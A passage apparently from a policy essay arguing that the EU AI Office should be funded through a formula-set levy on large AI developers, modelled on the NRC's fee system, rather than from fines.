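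Money shouldn't be the obstacle, since 160 staff at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $32 million a year, less than five days of the periodic penalty for a developer with $50 billion of revenue. The AI Office can't pay its staff from fines, which go into the EU's general budget. This is sensible, since officials shouldn't have a financial reason to punish anyone. A fixed levy on large developers would be better, and the NRC already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The legislature should set the levy by a formula based on revenue or computing power, so that developers can't bargain over it with the officials who inspect them.
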